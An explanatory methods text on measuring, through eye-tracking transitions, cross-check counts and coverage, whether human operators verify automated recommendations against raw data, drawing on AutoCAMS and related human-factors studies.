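# Measuring how people check automated recommendations against raw data: gaze transitions, cross-check counts and transition entropy

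## What gaze can show about checking an automated recommendation

An automated aid is a system, built on AI or older techniques, that gives a person an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommendation. The person can accept the output as it stands or look at the evidence behind it first. Eye tracking, which records where someone looks from moment to moment, is one way to find out which they did.

Suppose a chemical plant operator sees the message "The coolant pump has failed" and must press Accept or Reject. Beside the message are two gauges, one for coolant flow and one for reactor temperature. The flow gauge reads zero, as it would after a pump failure, but it would also read zero if the pump were running and the flow sensor had broken. Only the temperature gauge can distinguish the two cases, because the temperature rises when the coolant really stops.

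The message is the recommendation, meaning the aid's on-screen output. The gauges are the raw data, the source evidence a person can check the recommendation against. In other settings, the raw data may be an X-ray, a patient's records or code written by a programming agent.

### What the decision leaves open

Suppose the pump really has failed. One operator reads the message and presses Accept at once. Another reads both gauges, sees the temperature rising and then presses Accept. Both give the right answer, and the log of decisions doesn't show which of them checked the gauges.

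A log of operators' decisions can contain very little evidence of whether they checked. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases (this proportion is its reliability) and each operator handles 20 cases. Someone who never checks accepts all 20 recommendations, while someone who always checks and always reads the gauges correctly accepts 18 and rejects two. Their decisions differ in only two cases, so any evidence of checking has to come from those two. At 95% reliability, it has to come from one. This is a problem because people are more likely to monitor highly reliable aids too little, according to research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019).

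Studies of AI advice still often measure only the participant's decision. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts each trial by whether the participant followed or overrode the advice and whether the advice was correct. Participants followed correct advice on 67.8% of trials in one interface condition and 77.4% in another, while their rate of overriding incorrect advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed the aid more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. These rates measure reliance, but they don't show whether the second group looked at the evidence less, or looked just as much and gave it less weight.

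Cases where the aid is wrong are more informative, but they are also ambiguous. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says people make such errors either because they overlook cues that point to the mistake or because they regard the system as superior to their own judgement. In the plant, one operator might press Accept without looking at the temperature gauge, while another might see that the temperature is steady but believe the message anyway. A correct rejection doesn't prove that the operator checked either, since someone who distrusts the aid in general, or who guesses, can reject a wrong diagnosis without looking at the gauges.

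Some researchers have therefore started to code how people reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, studied people reading chest X-rays with AI advice and distinguished "no-verify adopt" from "verify-then-adopt". They classified trials by recorded actions, such as zooming into the image, and also used eye tracking.

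### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. Complacency is checking less than the situation calls for. Automation bias, in the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information", so it concerns how much weight a person gives the aid's output against everything else. The two often occur together but can occur separately. The operator who read the steady temperature and still accepted the diagnosis was not complacent, because they had checked everything there was to check.

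Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt and colleagues find that they mostly share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs worse as a result. The last element complicates measurement. Some researchers have argued that one can infer complacency only when an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues call somewhat circular. This reasoning uses the missed error to prove that the operator checked too little, then uses the lack of checking to explain the missed error. Researchers can instead compare how often the person monitored with how often they should have. That requires a standard, which is hard to set, and a record of checking that does not depend on how the case turned out, which gaze can supply.

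Gaze data cannot show how much checking is enough, and a low rate of checking is not automatically a fault. An operator who has several other jobs and an aid that is almost never wrong may be right to focus on the other jobs. Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention in this way may be rational, and that complacency may arise only when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In one study they describe, complacency rose with the aid's reliability when operators had several tasks, but reliability made no difference when they had only one.

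*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against grading reliance by outcome, as most studies do. Outcome grading treats accepting a recommendation as appropriate if the aid turned out to be right, so it depends on facts that came out only afterwards. The paper contrasts this with a strategy-graded standard, which treats deferring to the aid as appropriate when the aid can be expected to do better than the person would. By that standard, an operator can make a commission error and still have followed a sensible policy. Whether a gaze record shows complacency therefore depends on which standard a study uses, since the same record can suggest negligence under one and efficiency under the other.

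### From eye movements to areas and visits

The eye moves over a display in jumps, called saccades, and is nearly still between them. These still periods, called fixations, typically last 200 to 300 milliseconds. Vision is largely suppressed during saccades, so people take in detail during fixations.

Fixations are recorded as screen coordinates, so researchers divide the display into areas of interest, or AOIs, to identify what a person looked at. The plant display needs three: the message, the flow gauge and the temperature gauge. The analyst labels each fixation with the AOI it falls in. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a default label of "none" for fixations outside every AOI, and warns that changing the size or shape of an AOI can change a study's results.

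A dwell is one visit to an AOI, made of one or more consecutive fixations in it. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a study of error detection in a cockpit, measures a dwell from entry to exit and treats each return as a new dwell. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that such terms can differ substantially in meaning. Their example is an international standard for drivers' glances, which also includes the time of the saccade leading into the area.

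A transition is a move of gaze from one AOI to another. Two consecutive fixations in the same AOI make a self-transition. If the operator fixates on the message twice, the flow gauge once, the message once more and then the temperature gauge twice, these six fixations make four dwells, three transitions and two self-transitions. All three transitions are also cross-checks, which are transitions between the recommendation and the raw data in either direction. The path from the message to the flow gauge and back is a round trip.

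### Why dwell time is not enough

The obvious measure is how long people looked at the raw data. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* traces the use of the share of viewing time spent on an area back to studies of instrument scanning by Fitts and colleagues. This measure is easy to compute and useful. An operator who spent no time looking at either gauge almost certainly did not check the diagnosis against them.

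Gaze is harder to interpret when people do look at the raw data. Three hypothetical operators each spend four seconds on the message and three on the gauges.

| Operator | Path of gaze, with seconds in each dwell | Time on message | Time on gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | message 2, flow 1.5, message 1, temperature 1.5, message 1 | 4 s | 3 s |
| B | flow 1.5, temperature 1.5, message 4 | 4 s | 3 s |
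| C | message 2, flow 1.5, message 1, flow 1.5, message 1 | 4 s | 3 s |

Operator A reads the diagnosis and looks at each gauge in turn, returning to the message each time. Operator B glances over the gauges, perhaps as part of a routine scan, then reads the message and decides. B may have compared the diagnosis with remembered readings, or may not have compared anything. Operator C goes back and forth diligently, but only between the message and the flow gauge, which reads zero whether the pump or the sensor has broken. Breaking down the time spent on the gauges by individual gauge would reveal C's pattern but would not distinguish A from B, whose times are identical for all three areas. Dwell time records how long a person looked at each area but not in what order, and whether they compared the recommendation with the evidence depends partly on that order.

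Real data can show the same gap between transitions and dwell share. In Han and colleagues' experiment, when the AI advice was wrong, participants who could open a card of cues for checking the X-ray moved their gaze between advice and image 8.52 times per case, against 6.04 times for those without the card. The share of decision time spent on the image did not differ detectably, so an analysis of the share alone would have missed the card's effect. Total time on the image did rise, from 4.26 seconds without the card to 5.12 with it. One experiment with 56 people and one display does not establish that transitions always differ when shares do not.

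A long dwell is also hard to interpret. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues note that people look longer at things they find difficult, whether because of low contrast, clutter or material that is hard to understand. Three seconds on the temperature gauge could mean a careful reading or a badly printed scale. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a systematic review covering 23 comparative studies, did not count longer viewing as evidence of comprehension or trust unless the task or another measure supported that interpretation.

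### Looking and seeing

Transitions, like every measure of gaze, show where someone looked but not what they saw. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues point out that people in visual search experiments sometimes look at the target, carry on searching and return to it later. Gaze is better evidence of what someone did not see. If an object is too small or too crowded to recognise from a distance and the person's gaze never came near it, they cannot have read it. On a sparse display, however, people can identify an object without looking straight at it. A control room operator might see that a large, isolated dial points to zero while looking at the message beside it.

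People can also see the evidence without understanding it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had programmers oversee a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a defect, the programmer did some evaluation beyond the compulsory test. In only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they missed what the evidence meant. Activity was a poor guide to checking, and so were general measures of eye movement. Across all participants, fixations per minute were lower on tasks where people fixed the defect, but among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the rate was higher on the task where they fixed it. A large part of the reason is probably that a fixation rate takes no account of what the person was looking at. Han and colleagues caution that even transitions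 between advice and image may reflect uncertainty, a hard case or a demanding interface as well as checking.

### Four families of index

Researchers use four families of indices to approximate checking, all computed from fixations labelled by AOI. The transition matrix gives how often, or with what probability, gaze moves from each AOI to each other one. For example, one cell might show how often the operator's gaze moved from the message to the temperature gauge. Cross-check counts and rates pool all moves between the recommendation and the raw data, as a total or per unit of time. Coverage is the share of the raw data needed to verify the recommendation that the person looked at before deciding. Entropy measures describe the whole pattern of looking. Stationary gaze entropy (SGE) measures how evenly gaze is spread over the AOIs, and gaze transition entropy (GTE) measures how unpredictable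 the next AOI is, given the current one.

These indices rank even the three operators above differently. A and C each make four cross-checks and B makes only one, so C looks as thorough as A by that count. Judged by coverage, B looks as thorough as A, because both have complete coverage and C has only half. Transition entropy is highest for A, because A's gaze moves from the message to either gauge, while every move B and C make is predictable from the area they are in. But an operator whose gaze wandered at random would have even higher entropy.

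Which index best captures checking depends partly on how each one changes with the aid's reliability and with task pacing, meaning how fast cases arrive and how much time the person has for each. An operator with five seconds per case will make fewer cross-checks than one with twenty, even if both are equally suspicious of the aid, so a researcher who ignores pacing could easily mistake time pressure for trust in the aid.

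## Deciding which looks would complete a check

Coverage is the share of the needed raw data that a person looked at before deciding, so computing it requires a list of that data. Researchers have to draw up a separate list for each recommendation, because a flow gauge that matters for a pump diagnosis may have no bearing on the next alarm, and reading it then would not count as a check.

### Drawing up the list

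For the coolant pump, a researcher can start by listing the plant states that someone might confuse with a pump failure, then write down what each gauge would show in each state.

| State of the plant | Flow gauge | Temperature gauge |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has failed | zero | rising |
| The pump is running but the flow sensor has broken | zero | steady |
| The pump is running but the reactor is overheating for another reason | normal | rising |

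An operator who checks only the flow gauge can't rule out the broken sensor, and one who checks only the temperature gauge can't rule out overheating from another cause. The operator needs both readings to confirm the message, so both gauges go on the list.

Rejecting the message can take fewer looks than confirming it. A steady temperature is enough to refute it, so an operator who sees one can reasonably press Reject without reading the flow gauge, even though coverage is then only 50%. But an operator who accepts the message at 50% coverage has left a rival explanation open. Coverage is therefore easiest to compare across cases where the aid is right, because nothing on the list then contradicts it and operators have no good reason to stop early.

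Which looks belong on the list depends on which rival explanations the researcher has considered. A blocked coolant pipe, for example, would also produce zero flow and a rising temperature. If pipes block in this plant, the operator needs a third reading, perhaps the current drawn by the pump's motor. A researcher who leaves that reading off the list will count incomplete checks as complete.

### How the AutoCAMS experiments did it

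Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology developed this approach in experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. A red alarm then lights up and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, which the operator can check against tank levels, flow rates and a history graph for each of five subsystems. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for 10 seconds. The click log therefore records which raw data each person called up, and when, without an eye tracker.

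Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, decided which clicks mattered by analysing the task fault by fault and sorting the readings into two sets. The relevant readings are all those that could in principle help someone check the diagnosis, and the necessary ones are the subset without which the check stays ambiguous. The simplest faults had two necessary readings, and more complex ones had three or four. The most complex faults required two readings and two interventions, in which the operator had to act on the system to tell two possible diagnoses apart. An eye tracker can record a look at the result of an intervention but not the intervention itself, so a gaze study of such faults also needs a log of control actions.

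The researchers then computed two measures. Information sampling is the percentage of necessary readings that the person opened between the alarm and the decision:

information sampling = 100 × (necessary readings opened) / (necessary readings on the list)

This score measures coverage using clicks instead of looks. Reopening a reading or opening one that is not on the list does not raise the score. Verification time runs from the alarm until the person accepts or rejects the diagnosis, whether or not that decision is right.

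Average coverage depends on how it is calculated. If someone opens both readings for a two-reading fault, then two of the four for another, the mean of the two cases is 75%, but pooling the readings gives four out of six, or 67%. The same average can also result from very different habits. Average coverage of 92% could come from a whole group that occasionally skips a reading, or from a few people who accept everything unread while the rest check thoroughly. Reporting the share of cases with complete coverage alongside the mean helps to distinguish these patterns.

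The choice between counting relevant readings and counting only necessary ones can change the result. In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues report, 42 students worked with an aid through three 40-minute blocks. They opened fewer of the relevant readings with each block, but kept opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary ones. The decline in relevant readings suggests growing complacency, while the steady rate for necessary readings suggests that the students were learning what they could safely leave out. Counting every look at the raw data would have shown mostly the decline.

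### What one early failure changed

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used these measures to study how people's experience with an aid affects their checking. They trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to diagnose faults by hand, and admitted only those who passed a test on a second day. The participants knew which gauges mattered, so they are unlikely to have skipped any out of ignorance. The experimenters also told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check it.

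The students worked in four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid gave five correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session, and for the other two it gave 20. In one group of each pair, the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students made a commission error by following the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No early failure | Early failure |
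|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both lengths together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

People who had seen the aid fail early were significantly less likely to follow it when it later made an error. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no detectable difference.

The researchers compared information sampling only in the two longer-session groups, and only for correct diagnoses. Participants who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The gap persisted through all four half-hour blocks, even though trust ratings in the early-failure group slowly recovered.

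Verification time did not differ detectably between the same two groups, which may be because the extra readings took so little time. By a rough calculation, a gap of 5.4 percentage points on faults with three necessary readings amounts to about one extra reading in every six faults. If a reading takes four seconds, that adds well under a second to the average fault. Verification time also includes everything else people do before deciding, such as reading the message, thinking and attending to other tasks, so such a small difference would be hard to detect.

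Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that the nearly perfect sampling after an early failure reduced the risk of commission errors. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. In the two groups whose sampling they compared, three people who had not experienced an early failure made the error, compared with two who had. Most of the overall difference came from the shorter sessions, for which the paper gives no sampling figures.

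Even when groups differ in verification time, the difference may not reflect how much they checked. Manzey and colleagues found that participants spent less time on verification when the aid would carry out the whole repair for them than when it gave only a diagnosis. But the measured time ran until participants sent a repair order, and those given only a diagnosis had to pick the order from a menu by hand, so some of their extra time may have gone on using the menu. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, participants who knew that the system could make errors spent less time on one level of the information than the control group (121 seconds on average against 234), yet clicked slightly more often (33 times against 28). The spread within each group was wide. Neither measure shows whether participants opened the pages that would have exposed a bad recommendation.

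### Opened but not taken in

Reichenbach and colleagues also examined the 11 commission errors one by one. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked the participant what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other.

Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, so their coverage was 100%, but they still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had opened. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower, and one could not report a critical relation between two readings. The fifth knew about all the contradictory evidence but followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

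Poor recall was much rarer among the 77 people who caught the mistake, only four of whom could not remember everything they had checked. The researchers compare the four inattentive errors to "looking but not seeing", in which people look at something without attending to it. But recall is imperfect evidence of attention, because people who reject a diagnosis over a low nitrogen flow have a reason to remember that flow. Those who accept the diagnosis may later reconstruct the reading from it, and the aid's wrong diagnosis implied a standard flow.

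Better evidence comes from the first experiment in the 2012 article. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its one wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. While the aid was right, the students who later made the error spent about as long on each reading as those who avoided it. When the aid was wrong, only those who caught the mistake slowed down. Noticing the contradiction may have caused the slowing, rather than the other way round. But someone who saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway would probably have slowed down too, so the others' unchanged pace suggests that most of them never noticed it.

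Another 14 students diagnosed the same fault without an aid, and 13 got it right, so the readings themselves were not the problem. A control group like this is a good way to test a list of necessary evidence, because it shows whether people can reach the correct answer from the raw data alone.

Both experiments logged mouse clicks but did not track eye movements. The researchers therefore knew that participants had opened a reading, but not whether they had looked at it. A well-trained participant could have clicked through the usual gauges while looking at the message. Eye tracking can show where participants looked, but people also miss things they look at. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, participants in a simulated air traffic control task sometimes failed to notice changes they were looking directly at.

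This limits every gaze index. Even where people must look at a gauge to check it, looking is not sufficient, so coverage gives only an upper bound on complete checks. If 70% of acceptances followed complete coverage, at most 70% followed a complete check, and the true figure may be much lower. In the 11 errors, coverage separates the six incomplete checks from the five complete ones but cannot distinguish the four people who missed the contradiction from the one who knew about it. Researchers have to ask participants whether they knew, as Reichenbach and colleagues did. It is best to ask after the last case, because the questions show participants what the study is about.

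### How often complete coverage fails

The share of commission errors that follow complete coverage varies widely between experiments. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment that used an earlier version of the task with the same 10-second readings. The table compares this experiment with the two later ones. The second experiment in the 2012 article has the same design and results as the 2010 study of 88 students, so it should not count as a replication.

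| Experiment | People with an aid | Readings opened when the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% of relevant readings | 74% | 20% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 92.0% or 97.4% of necessary readings | 12.5% | 5 of 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 93.5% of necessary readings | 43% | 11 of 18 |

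Manzey and colleagues also cite the experiment that introduced the sampling measure, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

Coverage predicted errors well in the 2008 experiment in the table. Over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, people who later caught its mistake had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, against 49% for those who missed it. In the first experiment of the 2012 article, the two groups did not differ detectably in how many necessary readings they opened, probably because nearly everyone opened nearly everything, so coverage varied little. When average coverage is above 90%, it is likely to explain few of the remaining errors, so it is useful to look at how long people spent on each reading as well.

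The same pattern appears outside process control. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system that sometimes raised a false alert about a safe medicine. To check an alert, they needed to open only the reference page for that medicine. Students who did not open it were more likely to withhold the medicine wrongly, but 45.9% of those who opened it made the same mistake. Among students who consulted references, those who acted on a false alert spent 23.6% of their task time on the references, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error.

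Viewing time thus captures information that a yes-or-no record of access misses. But viewing time expressed as a share of task time depends on the size of the task. In the same experiment, this share fell from 33.6% with three prescriptions to 19.5% with eight, although the proportion of students who opened the critical pages did not change detectably.

### When the data are always in view

On many displays the evidence is already visible, so only gaze shows which parts the operator consulted. The list of necessary readings can stay the same when looks are counted instead of clicks, although the two are not equivalent.

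Unlike a click, a look at a gauge can be accidental. The eyes may land there because the gauge lies between the message and the Accept button, or because something nearby flickered. These looks inflate coverage. One remedy is to count a gauge only after a dwell long enough to read it, which researchers can estimate by timing pilot participants. Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, so researchers can also compute coverage with a shorter and a longer one to see whether the conclusion changes.

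Peripheral vision causes the opposite error, because a dial read from the corner of the eye isn't counted as checked. Researchers can test for this before the study by asking people to keep their eyes on the message and report what the gauges show. If they can, the gauges need to be smaller or further from the message. Otherwise, measured coverage will be too low for reasons unrelated to complacency.

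Looking also takes less effort than clicking. An AutoCAMS operator has to move the mouse and read the gauge before it disappears, which may put off someone who would have glanced at it on an open display. There is some evidence that effort matters. Manzey and colleagues found that participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the middle ones and 91.1% for the most complex. With the most complex faults, participants whose aid would do the whole repair usually opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. On the other hand, trained participants who are told to cross-check may click through gauges that they would not have looked at on an open display. Either way, 92% in a click study is not a benchmark for a gaze study. An open display also lets people glance back and forth as often as they like, which makes cross-check counts possible.

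Finally, the researcher has to decide when looks start to count. In AutoCAMS, looks count from the alarm onward, which makes sense when a fault changes the readings. An X-ray is the same before and after the AI's advice appears, so a radiologist who studies the image before reading the advice already has the evidence. Counting only from the advice onward could give the most independent reader the lowest coverage. For evidence that does not change, the count should begin when the person can first see it.

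Starting the count too early also causes problems. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, cautions that glances at an automated process are informative only when trust in the automation is relevant. AutoCAMS participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds as a side task, and looks at that reading may have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues found that general monitoring and the checking of diagnoses can change separately. Participants whose aid had missed faults during training opened 19.1 readings per minute in the two minutes before a new fault, compared with 14.4 for those who had only been told it might fail. Once the aid had given a diagnosis, the two groups checked it to the same extent. An analyst who pooled all looks at the readings would have wrongly concluded that the first group checked diagnoses more carefully.

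## Building the transition matrix and counting cross-checks

A transition matrix counts how often an operator's gaze moves from each area (the rows) to each other area (the columns). It therefore keeps some of the order in which the operator looked at the areas, which coverage does not record.

Researchers counted gaze transitions long before eye trackers could automate the work. Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949), in *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots*, filmed the eyes of 40 US Air Force pilots during instrument landing approaches and worked through the film frame by frame. Six flight instruments and an engine panel allow 42 different gaze moves from one to another, and four of these made up 59% of all the moves counted. To learn which instruments should sit close together on the panel, the researchers added the moves in both directions for each pair, as in a cross-check count, and called the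 sum a link value.

### Drawing the areas

Besides the message (R), the flow gauge (D1) and the temperature gauge (D2), the matrix needs a fourth area for everything else (O). O includes other gauges, blank space and anything off the screen. It should also include the Accept and Reject buttons, even if they are inside the message box. Otherwise, operators who glance at a button before pressing it will seem to have looked back at the message.

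Each necessary gauge gets its own area. Merging the two gauges into one "raw data" area would leave the number of cross-checks unchanged, but the analyst could no longer tell whether an operator had read both gauges or the same one twice.

The areas also need space between them. Hooge and colleagues advise a margin around each object at least as wide as the eye tracker's error. For accurate trackers, that error is about half a degree of visual angle, or half a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. They warn that fixations can be assigned to the wrong area when areas are small and close together.

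One misplaced fixation hardly affects viewing time, since it moves only about a quarter of a second from one area to another, but it can distort a count of transitions much more. If an operator is reading the message and one fixation in the middle is recorded in D1 by mistake, a single dwell on R becomes R D1 R, which adds two false cross-checks and a false round trip. The best protection is to design the display with a wide gap between the message and the gauges. Analysts can also repeat the count with slightly larger and smaller areas, as Hooge and colleagues suggest for AOI measures in general, to see whether the result changes.

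### Turning fixations into dwells

The next step is to merge consecutive fixations in the same area into one dwell. People need several fixations to read a message and may need only one to read a dial, so the probabilities in a matrix built from unmerged fixations depend heavily on how much there is to read in each area.

Suppose an operator makes nine dwells of three fixations each. Four dwells are on the message, including the last one, and after each of the other three the operator looks at a gauge. If transitions are counted between dwells, all three transitions from the message lead to raw data, so the probability of going from the message to raw data is 100%. If they are counted between fixations, the message has 11 outgoing transitions, eight of which are self-transitions, and the probability falls to 27%. A longer message would lower it further, even if the operator checked just as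 much. The number of cross-checks is the same under both methods.

Self-transitions are a bigger problem when the matrix is built from raw gaze samples. Harris, Glover and Spady (1986), in *Analytical Techniques of Pilot Scanning Behavior and Their Application*, used samples taken 30 times a second. At that rate, a two-second look at an instrument produces 59 self-transitions and one move away. A tracker that takes 250 samples a second would record 499 self-transitions for the same look. Harris and colleagues therefore left self-transitions out when calculating the percentage of moves that linked each pair of instruments. They still used self-transitions to calculate average dwell time, by dividing the total number of samples on an instrument by the number of moves into it and converting the result to seconds.

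Merging fixations can leave some self-transitions behind. Gao, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations*, tracked 40 clinicians treating a cardiac arrest in virtual reality. They merged neighbouring fixations on the same object if the gap was 300 milliseconds or less, which reduced 55,670 fixations to 20,628. But each of their areas covered several objects, so a look from one colleague to another still counted as a self-transition within "other team members". They reported self-transitions as a separate rate and left them out of their measure of how unpredictable gaze was. For a study of checking, the simplest approach is to merge all consecutive fixations within an area and report dwell times separately.

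Gaps in the recording can also hide cross-checks. If the tracker loses the eye during a quick glance at the gauge, the sequence R D1 R is recorded as R, a gap, then R. An analyst who merges across the gap will count one long look at the message instead of a round trip.

### Cutting the record

The record for each case runs from when the recommendation appears until the person accepts or rejects it. Looks at unchanging evidence before the recommendation appears can count towards coverage, but not as cross-checks.

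People often look at the data after a decision for reasons other than checking it. In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023) recorded people correcting faults in a simulated chemical plant. They divided each record into a diagnosis phase, from the alarm to the first control action, and an execution phase, from the first action to the last. Among participants who succeeded, moves between the graph of the faulty variable and the slider that controlled it made up a larger share of transitions during execution, when people were watching the effects of their own actions. Moves from the variable's label to its graph appeared only during diagnosis. An analyst who pooled the two phases could therefore think people were checking their diagnosis when they were monitoring the repair. Balaji and colleagues also mention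 that people keep scanning the display after they finish the task.

### Counting the moves

Each of the three sequences below has nine dwells and therefore eight transitions. They are new examples and do not describe operators A, B and C from the earlier comparison of dwell times.

- **A:** R D1 R D1 R D1 R D1 R
- **B:** R D1 D2 R D2 D1 R D1 R
- **C:** O D1 O R O D2 O D1 O

To fill in the matrix, the analyst goes through the sequence one pair at a time and adds one to the matching cell. Sequence B begins with R D1, so the first count goes in row R, column D1, and the next pair is D1 D2. This is the finished matrix for B, with each count also shown as a percentage of its row total.

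| From | To R | To D1 | To D2 | To O | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 2 (67%) | 1 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 3 |
| D1 | 2 (67%) | – | 1 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 3 |
| D2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | – | 0 (0%) | 2 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The diagonal is empty because consecutive dwells cannot be in the same area. B visits the message four times, but row R adds up to three because the record ends on the fourth visit. The analyst counts cross-checks by adding the three moves from R to the gauges and the three moves from the gauges to R, for a total of six.

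### Dividing each row by its total

The percentages in row R show where gaze went when it left the message. Dividing every cell by the total number of transitions instead gives each transition's share of the total. In B, the transition from R to D1 accounts for 67% of transitions out of R and 25% of all transitions.

It isn't always clear which of these a paper reports. Cao and Sweetser (2026), in *Strategic Gaze*, tracked 32 people playing a card game and gave a formula that divides by the total number of transitions. But for the winners they report 51% for moves from the enemy's intended action to the player's cards, 45% from the enemy's status to the cards, and 48% from the potions to the enemy's intended action. These add up to 144%, so they must be shares of the moves leaving each area.

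Row percentages also don't show how much looking took place. In both A and B, every move away from the message goes to raw data, so the probability is 100%. It would also be 100% for someone who glanced at one gauge once and never looked back. The row totals therefore need to appear beside the percentages.

Short records make this worse, because a few moves determine every percentage. Four areas allow 12 different moves, and B makes only eight moves. Gao and colleagues made their estimates more stable by adding 0.5 to every cell in each row that had any data. This barely changes a row with hundreds of moves, but it would change B's matrix a lot. Row R would become 50% to D1, 30% to D2, 10% to O and 10% back to R. The probability of going from the message to raw data would fall from 100% to 80%, although the operator never went anywhere else from the message. Row O has no moves from which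 to calculate percentages, so it is best left blank. Some entropy calculations require a value there, but any value the analyst enters would be an assumption.

Combining cases is usually better than adding imaginary moves. An analyst can add up the counts from all of one person's cases in the same experimental condition and then divide each row by its total.

### Keeping people separate

Combining different people is riskier. Suppose one operator looks away from the message 90 times and goes to a gauge 81 of those times, while another looks away 10 times and goes to a gauge once. Their individual probabilities are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. Pooling their counts instead gives 82 out of 100, or 82%, which mostly describes the first operator.

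A pooled matrix is useful for visualizing the group's gaze. But comparisons between conditions need one value per person, because transitions from the same operator are not independent observations. A statistical test that treats them as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence.

### Choosing which cross-checks to count

The same three sequences give different results depending on the definition.

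| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from R to raw data | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Moves from raw data to R | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Cross-checks, both directions | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Round trips | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Cross-checks after removing O | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A has the most cross-checks but the worst coverage. All eight are between the message and the flow gauge, so the last six add little unless the reading changes. B has fewer because it twice moves directly from one gauge to the other, and those moves don't count as cross-checks. This is a weakness of the measure, because operators who read the same evidence can get different counts. An operator who reads the message, then both gauges, then the message again makes two cross-checks, while one who also returns to the message between gauges makes four. The operator with the lower count may have a better memory.

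In Cao and Sweetser's card game, losing players looked back and forth more between two displays about the enemy, while winning players looked more often from the enemy's status to the cards they could play. The differences were modest, at four to seven percentage points, and the paper reports no separate tests of them. Still, they are a reason not to assume that more back-and-forth looking means better use of the evidence.

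One-way counts can help when direction matters. A move from R to a gauge suggests that the person went to the evidence after reading the advice. A move from a gauge to R may only be the person's first look at the advice. Counting that first look as a cross-check makes little difference in a long record, but it can change the result when there are only one or two cross-checks per case.

A round trip requires both moves but can include several stops, so the analyst needs to check how the software finds round trips. Balaji and colleagues counted sequences of three areas, such as graph, slider, graph. A search for three-area sequences in B would find R D1 R at the end but miss R D1 D2 R and R D2 D1 R, because each has two gauges between the visits to R. The analyst can find all three round trips by temporarily relabelling both gauges as D and merging neighbouring dwells, which turns B into R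 D R D R D R.

The cross-check count for sequence C depends on whether O is kept. The operator looks at the message and both gauges but always looks somewhere else in between, so with O kept there are no direct cross-checks. Removing O turns C into D1 R D2 D1, which has two cross-checks but still no round trip, because the operator looked at the message only once.

It is reasonable to count those two cross-checks if each dwell in O was a brief fixation on the blank space between panels, since the operator then went almost straight from the gauge to the message. They are doubtful if the operator spent each dwell talking to a colleague for 20 seconds. Removing O can also hide an interruption completely, because R O R becomes one long dwell on the message. Gao and colleagues discarded fixations that fell outside their seven areas, so some of their transitions may skip over looks elsewhere.

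A sensible compromise is to keep O in the record and report direct cross-checks separately from indirect ones, in which the person spent less than, say, a second in O. The limit is arbitrary, so the direct count should always appear too.

### Turning counts into rates

People handle different numbers of cases and take different amounts of time, so researchers usually convert the cross-check count to a rate. Suppose an operator handles 40 cases in an hour and the aid gives a recommendation in 10 of them. The operator makes 30 cross-checks, and the recommendations are on screen for a total of five minutes before the operator decides.

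| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per case | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
| Per recommendation | 30 / 10 | 3 |
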